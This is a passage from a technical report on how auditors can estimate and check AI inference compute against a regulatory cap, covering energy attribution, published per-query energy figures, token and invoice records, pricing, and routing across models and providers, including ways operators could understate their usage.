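Here E(S) is the energy that the group S would use if it ran without the others. Suppose A would have used 800 joules alone, B would have used 400, and the two together used 1,000. A adds 800 joules if it joins first and 600 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 700 joules. B adds 400 or 200, so its share is 300, which gives a third way of dividing the same batch's energy.

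But A and B did not run alone, so nobody measured the 800 or the 400. In production, the provider observes only E(N), the energy of the whole group. To get the other values, it has to replay the requests in every combination, which takes 2^N − 1 runs for N requests, or 255 runs for eight requests and more than 10^38 for 128.

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) proposes a shortcut called StepSplit. In each pass through the model, some energy is shared by the whole batch, mostly for reading the model's weights from memory, and the rest depends on the individual request. StepSplit divides the shared energy of each pass equally among the requests in that pass, then adds each request's own energy. In the example, the shared energy is 200 joules, A's own energy is 600 and B's is 200, so StepSplit again assigns 700 joules to A and 300 to B.

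With continuous batching, removing one request changes how the serving program groups the others, so StepSplit also replays the scheduling decisions on an ordinary processor and adds a correction. For 8 to 128 requests, the paper reports errors of 0.5 to 6.4%, against 20.6 to 71.7% for the comparison method. These errors measure the distance from the Shapley value, so a low error means that the provider has applied that rule accurately, though other rules for dividing the energy are possible.

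An auditor checking a cap on an operator's total inference can ignore how each batch's energy is divided among its requests, because any rule whose shares add up to the batch's energy gives the same total. The division matters a great deal for a limit on one customer, or on inference for AI research, because a single batch may mix requests from several customers and for several purposes. A provider that could choose the rule after the queries had run could make one customer's use look smaller without changing a meter reading.

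### What the published figures count

The best-known figures for a single query are fairly close. A 2025 study by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimates 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, and Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal, published estimates for current closed models, made with a method called CLEER. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?* reports some of the results, which are for a typical conversation rather than a single query.

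| Figure | Energy | Boundary | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | AI chips, rest of server, idle machines, cooling | Measured, then averaged for each model |
| Google, narrow version | 0.10 Wh | AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres | Measured |
| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o with 500 output tokens | 0.3 Wh | Chips with server and building overhead | Calculated from FLOP |
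| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary query | 0.31 Wh | Whole server and cooling | Simulated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | 3.91 Wh | Whole server and cooling | Simulated |
| CLEER, typical chat with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.36 Wh | AI chips, rest of server, idle machines, cooling | Estimated from open models |
| CLEER, typical chat with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 Wh | AI chips, rest of server, idle machines, cooling | Estimated from open models |

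Google's figure is one model's average energy per prompt, not a measurement of any particular prompt. Elsworth and colleagues divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it served, ranked the models by the result, and reported the average for the model that served the median prompt. They chose the median because a few prompts, with very long answers or on underused machines, consume a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user but unsuitable for calculating a total.

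Suppose 40% of prompts go to a model that uses 0.1 Wh per prompt, 30% to one that uses 0.24 Wh and 30% to one that uses 2 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.71 Wh. An auditor who multiplied the median by the number of prompts would count about a third of the energy used. Oviedo and colleagues' results show a similar gap. A billion queries at their median of 0.31 Wh would use 0.31 GWh, but they estimate 0.73 GWh. Part of the difference comes from a factor of 1.31 that they apply for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. The rest comes from long answers, which the median does not reflect.

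They calculate the energy of a query from the speed of a server:

energy in Wh = PUE × server power in kW × output tokens / (3.6 × tokens per second)

A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, and the paper assumes it draws about 70% of that in normal use. With a PUE of 1.2 and a speed of 2,000 tokens per second across all users, a 300-token answer uses 0.36 Wh. Halving the speed doubles the energy. Because speed, power and answer length all vary, the paper also calculates the energy for 10,000 random combinations of them. The middle half of the results runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh.

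The figures from Google, Altman and Epoch AI all fall within that range, but this is weaker support than Oviedo and colleagues suggest, because the top of the range is nearly four times the bottom and neither Google nor Altman gave the length of a query. Comparisons with known models are more informative. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which measures open models under realistic serving conditions, found 0.21 Wh for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, while the simulation gives 0.39 Wh. For Mixtral 8x22B, the adjusted measurement is 0.11 Wh and the simulation gives 0.06 Wh. The simulation can therefore be off by a factor of about two in either direction. Most such benchmarks measure only the GPUs, which may explain some of the gap for Llama but cannot explain the gap for Mixtral, where the measurement is higher than the simulation.

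Batching can affect energy per query more than any other factor in the table. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the AI Energy Score benchmark measured an average of 1.72 Wh with one request at a time, while ML.ENERGY measured a median of 0.04 Wh with requests batched. An operator that batches requests could understate its query count by reporting the first figure as its energy per query. An auditor who divided the energy on the electricity bill by that figure would count about one fortieth of the actual queries.

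Such figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. An estimate of energy per prompt made at the start of that year would have been 33 times too high by the end.

### Estimating closed models from open ones

Outsiders can measure an open model's energy use by running it on their own chips, but they can't do this with a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Sustainable AI Group therefore uses open models as stand-ins for closed ones. According to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*, the group's leaders, Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, previously worked together on the AI Energy Score.

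Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models from measurements of open ones. The group first measured more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs that varied the hardware, the batching and the way the model was spread over chips. It then matches each closed model to the open models closest to it in observed performance, and estimates its energy use from the power curves measured for those models. It adds the energy used by the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling. This gives an energy per token, which the group multiplies by the number of tokens in a standard chat or a standard session of agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps.

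The matching is the weakest part of the method for an auditor. Two models that perform alike to an outsider may run on different numbers of chips or in different batch sizes, and the provider can change either without telling anyone. Sustainable AI Group calibrates the estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed. This keeps the results realistic, but it also means that CLEER can't independently check those disclosures. The clearest example is Gemini, which Google runs on its own chips, called TPUs. Outsiders have no accessible tool to measure TPU energy directly, so the estimate relies on Google's published figure.

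Some of the assumptions also have a large effect on the estimates. The dashboard's default PUE is 1.45, an average for US data centres, whereas Google reports 1.09 for its own. Using the default instead of Google's figure raises an estimate by a third. The dashboard assigns every model the same number of tokens, although VTC News reports that Claude Sonnet produced nearly 60% more tokens than Claude Opus. An auditor with actual token counts could correct for this by multiplying them by CLEER's energy per token instead of using the standard sessions.

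The best test of CLEER's estimates would be measurements published by a provider for a model that CLEER had already estimated. Sustainable AI Group has said it would replace its own numbers with such data. According to VTC News, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond when Bloomberg asked them about the results.

### Predicting energy from tokens

Analytical models calculate energy from the work that a request requires. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, count the arithmetic operations and the bits that move between the chip and its memory, and give each a price in energy:

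energy = 0.52 picojoules × FLOP + 11.68 picojoules × bits moved × a correction for inefficiency

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The two energy values come from published measurements of the H100. The correction, which grows with the size of the model, and several other factors come from fitting the formula to measurements by Caravaca and colleagues. The finished formula had errors of 27%, 23%, 5% and 27% on four measurements from that same study, for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. Because the formula had already been fitted to data from this study, these errors show how well it describes known results, and its errors on new hardware or a new serving program could be much larger.

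The formula also assumes six FLOP per parameter per token, the standard figure for training, which includes a second pass through the model that takes more compute than the first. The usual figure for inference is two. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the compute part of the estimate is 0.061 Wh with six and 0.020 Wh with two. Switching to two without refitting the other factors would lower the total estimate from 0.171 to 0.130 Wh, compared with a measured 0.179 Wh. The error for this model, currently the smallest of the four, would grow from 5% to 27%. The fitted factors probably compensate for the overcounted FLOP, so an auditor should not use the formula to infer FLOP from energy.

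The estimates by Vartziotis and colleagues can also miss differences between similar models. They are the same for a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, but Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.179 Wh for the first and 0.233 Wh for the second. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found the same problem when it measured 86 versions of open models and compared them in pairs. In 18 to 24% of pairs, the model that generated fewer tokens used more energy, and the number of parameters was an even poorer guide.

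Another approach is to train a program on benchmark data to predict a query's energy use. In *SEALing the Gap*, Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 3,000 measurements of open models. Its inputs are token counts, model size, GPU type, delay per token and scores on tests of ability. For models within the range of sizes in the data, the average error was 5% for prefill and 7% for decode. The errors rose to 25% and 32% for models above 111 billion parameters, the largest size in the data, and many of the models that an auditor would care about are above that size.

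Pathania and colleagues also tested it against outside measurements of two small Llama 2 models, using a 38-token prompt and a 64-token answer. They report an average error of 17.8%, but they appear to have divided the difference between the estimate and the measurement by the mean of the two. Relative to the measurement alone, the estimates were 22% and 17% too high.

These measurements can be a poor guide to energy use in production systems. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, used 350 joules, or almost 0.1 Wh, for its 64 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues estimate about the same energy for a 300-token answer from a model ten times the size on a fully loaded server. A program that predicted the benchmark perfectly could therefore still be wrong by an order of magnitude about a commercial service.

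### From energy back to compute

To convert an energy figure into FLOP, an auditor needs the chip's peak speed, its power draw and its utilisation:

FLOP = energy in joules × peak FLOP per second × utilisation / power in watts

Epoch AI gives a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a power of 700 watts for an H100. Baker and colleagues used a peak twice as high, which matches the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An auditor therefore has to know which number format a utilisation figure refers to.

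The earlier request, with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model, requires 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second takes 2.1 seconds to process it. At 700 watts, that uses about 1,485 joules, or 0.41 Wh. At 40% utilisation and the same power, the same computation takes 0.53 seconds and uses 0.10 Wh, about a quarter of the energy.

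The utilisation an auditor assumes can determine whether an operator appears to have complied with a cap. A million such requests at 10% utilisation use about 410 kilowatt-hours and perform 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below the cap of 3 × 10^20 in the earlier example. An auditor who assumed 40% utilisation for the same energy use would calculate 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP and find a breach. A plausible source could lead an auditor to make this mistake. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) gives 30 to 60% as typical utilisation for inference, although it also notes that memory speed often limits inference.

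Mismatched measurement boundaries could also push the result above the cap. Epoch AI estimates that H100 clusters can use up to about 1,500 watts per chip once the servers and the building are included. If the auditor had the right utilisation but applied the chip's 700 watts to a reading from the building's meter, the result would be up to 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

Chips also draw less power at low utilisation, so assuming a fixed 700 watts exaggerates the gap between the two cases. If the chip drew 400 watts at 10% utilisation, the request would take 0.24 Wh, and the gap would still be a factor of about 2.3, down from four. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 497* (2026) makes the same point about whole clusters, whose power use alone reveals little about how much useful work they do.

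The auditor could run a known set of requests on the operator's own servers, with its usual model and batch sizes, and measure the energy per input token and per output token. The auditor could then compare declared tokens with metered energy directly and use FLOP only for the final figure. This would be better than calculating utilisation from the operator's token counts and chip time, because any tokens missing from the records would lower the calculated utilisation and make the energy appear to fit, so the energy record would no longer be independent evidence.

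### What an energy record must state

*Minibatch persistency* applies a rule that an audit could adopt: no energy value without a note of the mechanism that produced it. Its software tries the hardware counter first, then adds up power readings, and if both fail it records that the value is missing. It never records a missing value as zero, which would make the total look better than it was. For inference, a checkable record would need to state:

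- the energy in joules or watt-hours, with the start and end of the measurement
- the source of the number (a counter, power readings, a server meter or an estimate), with its known error and latest calibration
- the boundary, with separate values for chips, the rest of the server, idle time and cooling, and the PUE used
- the type and number of chips, and the number format of the arithmetic
- the model and version, with input, cached, reasoning and output tokens listed separately
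- the total for the batch or period from which the share comes, and the rule for dividing it
- whether the figure belongs to this request or is an average or median over many

With these fields, an auditor can add up the shares in each batch and compare the sum with the metered total. If the sum is lower and declared idle time doesn't explain the difference, the servers may have handled requests that the operator left out of its records. The auditor can also replay a sample of batches to test whether the provider followed its stated rule.

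## Reading token bills and invoices

An auditor without energy figures for each request will usually start from token counts and invoices. Token counts can give a fair estimate of computation once the auditor knows which tokens the chips processed. Invoices are much harder to convert into computation, because a dollar can buy very different amounts of it even at a single company.

### What the fields count

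AWS's *TokenUsage* describes the record that Amazon's cloud business returns with each request. The record lists input tokens, output tokens, their total, tokens read from the cache, and tokens written to the cache, with separate counts for tokens stored for five minutes and for one hour. Anthropic's record has similar counts, according to a February 2026 copy of its code library on Supermodel Tools. It also lists the region where the model ran and the number of requests to tools on Anthropic's own servers.

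| Field | Link to computation | Link to price |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the cache | Full prefill work | Ordinary input rate |
| Cache write | Full prefill work | May depend on storage time |
| Cache read | Almost no prefill work, though decoding still uses the stored results | Large discount |
| Output, including reasoning | One decoding step per token | Usually the highest rate |
| Region | None | May carry a surcharge |
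| Server tools | Indirect, when results return to the model as input | Often a fee per call |

A cache write takes the same arithmetic as ordinary input, because the model has to process the text before the provider can store the results. Storing them for longer affects the price and memory use, but not the FLOP count.

Providers can use the same field name for different counts, so an auditor needs a separate formula for each provider's records. According to Anthropic's field descriptions, as reproduced by the software developer Glitch9, a request's total input is the sum of the input, cache-write and cache-read fields. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are read from the cache, 150 are new and written to it, and 50 are new and not cached. Anthropic's input field would show 50. If the answer has 500 tokens, the model processes 700 tokens (200 new input and 500 output), but an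 auditor who added only the "input" and "output" fields would get 550. If another provider includes cached tokens in its input count, that count would be 1,000 for the same prompt, and the auditor would have to subtract 800.

The auditor also has to find out whether the provider's output token count includes reasoning tokens. Otherwise, the auditor may count them twice or leave them out.

Honestly reported token counts can also differ slightly from the visible text. According to Glitch9's copy, Anthropic converts each request into a format suited to the model and parses the output before returning it, so the output count is above zero even when Claude's answer is empty.

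A beta version of Anthropic's record, also on Supermodel Tools, has a field that splits a request into iterations. The field seems to exist for billing, so that customers can see which iterations reached the long-context threshold of 200,000 tokens, but it also helps in estimating computation. Two iterations with 100,000-token prompts have the same token total as one with a 200,000-token prompt, but attention takes twice as much arithmetic for the single long prompt.

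Adding up usage records can introduce errors. In its guide to tracking costs, Anthropic warns that when Claude uses several tools in one turn, all the messages from that turn share an ID, and developers should count each ID only once. If three messages repeat the same 1,500-token usage record, an auditor who adds them together would count 4,500 tokens instead of 1,500. Anthropic also describes the software's running dollar total as an estimate, so an invoice is better evidence of what the customer paid.

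### Converting dollars into FLOP

The French company Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026. Mistral (2026) reports that the model has 52 billion active parameters and list prices per million tokens of $0.70 for input, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports a launch discount of 50%. Mistral's page for the general release in November shows only the list prices.

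Mistral's prices also vary with the type of service. Aalborg University's *Models and Pricing* describes a 50% discount on requests that customers submit in batches for later processing. Mistral's *Pricing*, as of August 2026, adds 75% on some services for regional data controls, service guarantees, higher limits and extra support. If both rates apply to Large 4, a million requests with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens each would cost:

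| Terms | Bill | Computation | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $1,750 | 1.56 × 10^20 FLOP | 8.9 × 10^16 |
| Launch or batch discount | $875 | 1.56 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Enterprise rate | $3,062.50 | 1.56 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.1 × 10^16 |
| List price, 80% of input from the cache | $1,246 | 7.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^16 |

The first three rows cover identical work, yet the highest bill is 3.5 times the lowest. Caching cuts the arithmetic by 53% but the bill by only 29%, because output accounts for most of the cost. The launch discount is probably only marketing, but the batch discount may partly reflect a saving in chip time, since the provider can fill its batches and run them when demand is low.

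These differences are large enough to hide a breach. Suppose an operator sent two million of these requests in October at the launch price and paid $1,750. An auditor who applied the list price would calculate 1.56 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below the cap of 3 × 10^20 in the earlier example, but the operator would actually have used 3.12 × 10^20 FLOP.

Even with the right price list, the same dollar total can correspond to different amounts of compute. At list price, $1,750 buys either 2.5 billion input tokens, which take 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 833 million output tokens, which take 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Output may cost more because decoding occupies the chips for longer. If so, spending is a somewhat better measure of accelerator-hours than of FLOP.

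The auditor also needs to know which model the customer used. Mistral (2026) lists Small 4 with 6.5 billion active parameters and prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Mistral (2025) lists the older Large 3 with 41 billion active parameters, and its August prices were $0.50 and $1.50. For the same mix of input and output, a dollar bought 2.3 times as much arithmetic on Large 3 as on Small 4. Mistral also sells access to GLM 5.2, another company's model, so the seller's name on an invoice does not identify the model.

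Other companies can set their own prices for the same model. CloudPrice's price-comparison page *Mistral Large 3* lists four providers for that model, with output from $1.20 per million tokens, compared with Mistral's $1.50. The Japanese service FastMetal sells Large 4 for 121.52 yen per million input tokens and 373.48 yen per million output tokens before tax, according to Mynavi News' *FastMetal、Mistral AIの最新LLM「Mistral Large 4」を提供開始* (2026). These figures can't be converted from Mistral's list prices at a single exchange rate, because the input price implies 174 yen to the dollar and the output price implies 178. FastMetal's customers also pay in advance, so a payment in October may cover requests in December, or none at all if the customer never uses the credit.

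Some charges have no fixed relation to tokens. Mistral bills document reading by the page, speech by the minute and web searches by the thousand. In August it offered a moderation service and a model for writing proofs for free. It also has a free plan with limited access, and sells credits to users who exceed their plan's allowance. Within the allowance, a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for one request as for a thousand. A free user's requests use chips but produce no invoice.

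### Margins

A price also includes a margin, which outsiders rarely know. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary providers. One charges 6 cents for a token and spends 1 cent to generate it, and the other charges 7 cents and spends 4. Each dollar on an invoice therefore covers about 17 cents of cost at the first provider and 57 cents at the second.

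They propose an auction that would bring prices closer to cost. Each provider bids its estimated cost of serving a query, and the platform normally chooses the lowest bidder that meets a quality standard. The winner's payment depends on the other providers' bids rather than its own, and over time it approaches the second-lowest cost. A provider that overstates its cost therefore only risks losing the work, and one that understates it risks serving the query at a loss. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, the cheapest provider's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality standard.

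These margins come from an experimental platform, not from actual companies. The bids may interest an auditor more, because they would be better evidence of cost than a fixed price list. But cost includes hardware and energy, so the auditor would still need a factor to convert it into compute. A provider under a compute cap might also accept some losses in the auction if false bids helped it hide its computing.

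### The same tasks on different models

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 leading models on the same ten sets of test questions, except that one model could not do the set that required tools. The total cost per model ranged from $16.22 for DeepSeek-V3 to $768.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor of 47. These figures must be total dollars, although the results table labels them as dollars per million tokens, because they add up to $2,271.83, which together with about $500 for automated grading matches the paper's total of $2,771.84.

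Part of the spread comes from token counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat all had the same list price, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. On the nine sets that all three completed, Gemini cost $730, GPT-5 $355 and GPT-5-Chat $60. Because the prices were equal and the prompts nearly equal, most of the difference must come from output length, including reasoning. But the developers have not published these models' sizes, so an auditor could not convert the token counts into FLOP.

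DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison, because V3 and the reasoning model R1 are the same size and use about the same arithmetic per token. On a set of short competition math problems, V3 cost $0.15 to run and R1 cost $2.09, or 14 times as much. R1's output price was about 2.4 times V3's, so it must have generated nearly six times as many tokens. An auditor who assumed that computation rose in proportion to the bill would therefore estimate more than twice R1's actual computation.

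Size and cost are also weakly linked in more recent models. Tom's Hardware lists the cost per task in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, cost $2.01 per task, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion, cost $0.13. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 104 billion, cost $2.00. These costs depend on both the price per token and the number of tokens, so readers can't tell from them which model did more computing.

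### What a customer can see

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of a customer's records. The experiment used four OpenAI models, through hosted services, to translate the entry criteria of clinical trials into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It took 3,494 requests and about 5.44 million tokens (5.01 million of them prompt tokens), and cost about $5. Maji could not observe the chip type, chip-hours or utilisation, and chose to report requests, tokens and cost without guessing at the hardware.

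An outsider could still set a loose upper limit on the compute. At $2 an hour, $5 would rent an H100 for 2.5 hours, which at its 16-bit peak allows about 8.9 × 10^18 FLOP. If the models had 10 billion active parameters, an illustrative figure, the tokens would have taken about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, or about one-eightieth of that limit. The limit does not hold if the provider sold below cost. The estimate from tokens may also be too high, because many requests repeated the same instructions and vocabulary. Providers often cache such text, but Maji's totals do not separate cached tokens.

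The request counts also seem to leave out some of the work. For each of 96 documents, GPT-5.4-mini had to extract the criteria and then write a program, which makes 192 requests, exactly the number Maji lists for this model. However, the paper reports three complete runs of the experiment, which would need 576. The accounting probably covers only the main run for this model, and nothing suggests that Maji meant to hide the others. An auditor can check an operator the same way, by working out how many requests a known project needs and comparing that with the declared number.

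### Who gains from a false count

A supplier that sells tokens to an operator under a compute cap wants payment for all of them, including any the operator would like to leave out of its reported usage. The supplier's ledger can therefore expose a false declaration.

If the cap applies to the seller, the seller has an incentive to report a high token count to its customers and a low one to the regulator. An auditor can detect the difference by comparing customers' invoices with the seller's ledger. Asking the customers listed in the ledger to confirm their entries can show that those sales took place, but it cannot reveal a missing customer. To find missing customers, the auditor has to take names from another source, such as tax or payment records, and look for them in the ledger.

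A random sample of n customers finds at least one omission with this probability, where f is the share of customers missing from the ledger:

probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of payments are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the seller has a thousand customers and hides only the largest, the same sample has a 6% chance of including that customer. The auditor should therefore check the largest payments first and sample only the rest.

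Some differences between the two sets of records will have innocent causes. Li and colleagues' benchmark software retried a failed request up to ten times. The provider may have done some computing for each failed attempt, while the customer's final results show only one question. A customer with prepaid credits can pay in one month and use them in another. When a gateway resells tokens, its ledger and the provider's may both contain the same request. Anthropic has a field where a company can identify the party for which it sends a request, but the field is optional.

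The customer usually copies its token counts from the provider's response, so agreement between their records is only limited evidence that the counts are correct. The customer knows independently how many requests it sent, when it sent them and what text it received, but it may never see the reasoning tokens. If both ledgers show 500 output tokens, both may be wrong, and only a separate audit of the token count could detect the error.

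A buyer and seller who cooperate can defeat the comparison without any secret payment. In the example of two million requests at the launch price, the seller could invoice one million requests at list price instead. Bank records would still show $1,750, both ledgers would match, and half the computation would be missing from the accounts. The price would not look suspicious because Mistral did charge it to other customers.

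A seller can do something similar without the buyer's help by leaving hidden reasoning tokens off the bill and charging more for the visible ones. An auditor should therefore look for unusual prices per token as well as unusual token counts, although legitimate prices vary widely, which limits how much a price check can reveal.

### Use without an invoice

If staff at a laboratory such as OpenAI repeated Maji's experiment internally, the chips could do the same work, but there would be no sale and the only usage records would be the laboratory's own.

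The company might charge its research teams for computing, but this would not recreate the conflict between buyer and seller. A team may object to being charged for another team's requests, but neither team has much reason to object if the company leaves both teams' requests out of its declaration to a regulator. Management can also set the internal price at any level, including zero, so a reporting trigger based on actual spending might never apply to the teams' work.

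A regulator could require the laboratory to value internal tokens at the price it charges outsiders, much as tax authorities ask related companies to use market prices for trade between them. This would prevent the laboratory from avoiding the trigger by setting a low internal price. But the laboratory would still supply the token count, and an unreleased model would have no outside price.

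## Following a query across models, providers and regions

Many AI services send requests to more than one model, and the number of tokens is then a poor guide to the computation. Suppose a service receives one million queries of 1,500 tokens each and divides them among three dense models. By the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token, the computation is:

| Model | Share of queries | Computation | Share of computation |
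|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 70% | 1.68 × 10^19 FLOP | 13% |
| 70 billion parameters | 25% | 5.25 × 10^19 FLOP | 41% |
| 400 billion parameters | 5% | 6.00 × 10^19 FLOP | 46% |
| Total | 100% | 1.29 × 10^20 FLOP | 100% |

An auditor who assumed that the middle model answered every query would calculate 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, 62% too high. If the service moved five percentage points of its traffic from the smallest model to the largest, its computation would rise by 45%, to 1.88 × 10^20 FLOP, but its total queries and tokens would stay the same. Moving about 15 points would bring it to the cap of 3 × 10^20 FLOP in the earlier example.

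An auditor can estimate the mix of models without knowing which model handled every query. If the auditor can identify the models behind a random sample of 1,000 queries, the estimate would normally fall within about 12% of the true total, or within about 4% for a sample of 10,000. But the sample has to come from a complete list of calls over the whole period, and routing makes that list harder to compile.

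### Who sees which call

*The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source router for vLLM that picks both a model and a group of chips for each request, based on signals such as keywords, language and subject. When such a router sits inside one product, the user sees an answer and perhaps the product's name. The operator can see the query, the router's choice and the token count of every model involved. If the operator also owns the chips, no other company has a record of the choice.

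Sometimes the router calls no language model. With semantic caching, which Chen and colleagues also describe, it matches a new question to an earlier one with the same meaning and returns the stored answer. An auditor who multiplied the number of queries by an average amount of compute would count computation that never took place.

A cascade starts with a small model and passes the query to a larger one if the first attempt seems too weak. Chen and colleagues describe a version for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A classifier examines the request in about 10 milliseconds, a small model attempts it and estimates its confidence, and a large model takes over if that confidence is too low. They project cost savings of up to 78%, with accuracy within two percentage points of using only the large model. The user sees only the last answer. If an outside provider runs the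 small model, it sees an ordinary call and can't tell that the operator discarded the answer.

When a gateway chooses among several providers of the same model, the chosen provider can often identify only the gateway as its customer. The gateway can identify both the user and the provider, but not necessarily the chips that ran the query.

The gateway can also change a request before forwarding it. Chen and colleagues discuss shortening long prompts and removing descriptions of tools the model won't need. One method they cite cut the text sent at each step of an agent's work by about 95% in its developers' own test. The customer's token count could then be about 20 times the provider's. Both counts would be correct, but only the provider's would measure what the model processed.

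Cross-region serving sends requests to data centres in different places. Ansari found that the four large vendors documented this differently as of May 2026. Amazon's service could spread requests over several regions and offered logs for each. Anthropic let customers choose between "us" and "global". On Google's platform, customers who used other companies' models could log requests and responses only through a regional address, not the global one. OpenAI's standard platform had no comparable monitoring, although eligible customers could fix the region for a project.

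Ansari cautions that these records identify the region that admitted or routed a request but do not confirm which chip ran it. Knowing the region may be enough for a customer with a data-residency policy, but a regulator whose cap covers only chips in one country would need to know where the chips are.

The longest chains come from agents, which call models repeatedly and may pass parts of a task to other agents. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that agents make three to ten times as many model calls per user request as chatbots do. Each new call usually repeats the earlier text. If an agent makes five calls, starting with 1,000 input tokens and adding each 500-token answer to the next prompt, then without caching the models process 12,500 tokens, compared with 1,500 for a single call.

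Caching reduces how much of a conversation must be reprocessed with each call, but routing can undo the saving. Chen and colleagues note that agents spend 40 to 60% of a session waiting for tools, during which the server may discard the stored results. Those results are also lost to the next call if a router sends it to a different provider, which has never processed the conversation. The agent's software can list the calls it made itself, but if it handed a task to another company's agent, it may receive only the finished result.

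### Where the counts go wrong

A usage record may give only a product name or an option such as "automatic", without identifying the model. If requests under the same name fall into groups with clearly different speeds or prices per token, they may have been answered by different models. If the auditor could not identify the models, the computation for the million queries could be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, if the smallest model answered everything, to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, if the largest did. A provider may also replace a model without changing its name, and speed or answer length may then shift abruptly on one date. Neither sign proves a change of model, since prices vary for other reasons and a busy server also slows down, so the auditor would still have to test the model's identity.

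An auditor can estimate FLOP without knowing the chip or number format, but chip time and energy depend on both. At 10% utilisation, the example's 1.29 × 10^20 FLOP would take about 363 hours on an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 181 hours in 8-bit arithmetic. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* cites measurements that show a larger gap in energy. A 65-billion-parameter model used 3 to 4 joules per token on Nvidia's older V100 chips, while a 70-billion-parameter model used 0.39 joules per token on H100s with 8-bit arithmetic. An auditor who divided the H100s' energy use by the older figure would undercount the tokens by about nine tenths. An abrupt change in energy or chip time per token, with the same model and similar requests, suggests that the hardware or number format has changed.

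The number of chips needed to process the same tokens also depends on how an operator groups them. In Chen and colleagues' earlier work, sending short and long requests to separate groups reduced the number of GPUs needed by 17 to 39% on recorded production traffic. An auditor therefore could not infer the number of chips from the tokens alone.

Double counting happens when a gateway and a provider each record the same call. An auditor who added both ledgers for the million queries would get 2.59 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 1.29 × 10^20. Typical signs are pairs of records with the same token counts and nearly the same times but different identifiers. Deleting one record from every such pair risks removing a genuine retry, which looks much the same. If the gateway shortened the prompt, the duplicates' token counts won't match.

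Networks that spread one model over many machines add another kind of double counting. Ansari points to systems such as Petals, which can split a single request among machines in different places. If three machines each ran a third of a model's layers, each could correctly record 1,500 tokens, giving a total of 4,500 for one request. The FLOP total would still be correct if each machine counted only its own layers.

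Records that omit retries and discarded answers cause the opposite error. Suppose the service in the example used a cascade, so that every query started at the smallest model, 30% went on to the middle one and 5% reached the largest. The final answers would come from the three models in the same proportions as before. But if the discarded attempts were as long as the final answers, the total would be 1.47 × 10^20 FLOP, and records of the final answers alone would omit 12% of it. Failed attempts can leave a similar gap, especially if the provider does not charge for them. An auditor can find such calls by looking for entries in the provider's log that match no answer in the customer's log.

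The router's own computation is easy to overlook because nobody sells it separately. An 8-billion-parameter language model used as the router would add 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 12%, if it read all 1,000 input tokens of each query. A 1.5-billion-parameter router would add about 2%. Chen and colleagues aim for small routers, and one of their methods limits the text a router reads to about 512 tokens. But their design includes a safety classifier that checks every request, a second classifier that checks the requests flagged by the first, and models that check some answers for false statements. An auditor who finds busy chips that are assigned to a service but missing from its usage records should check whether they run models like these.

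### What routing experiments measured

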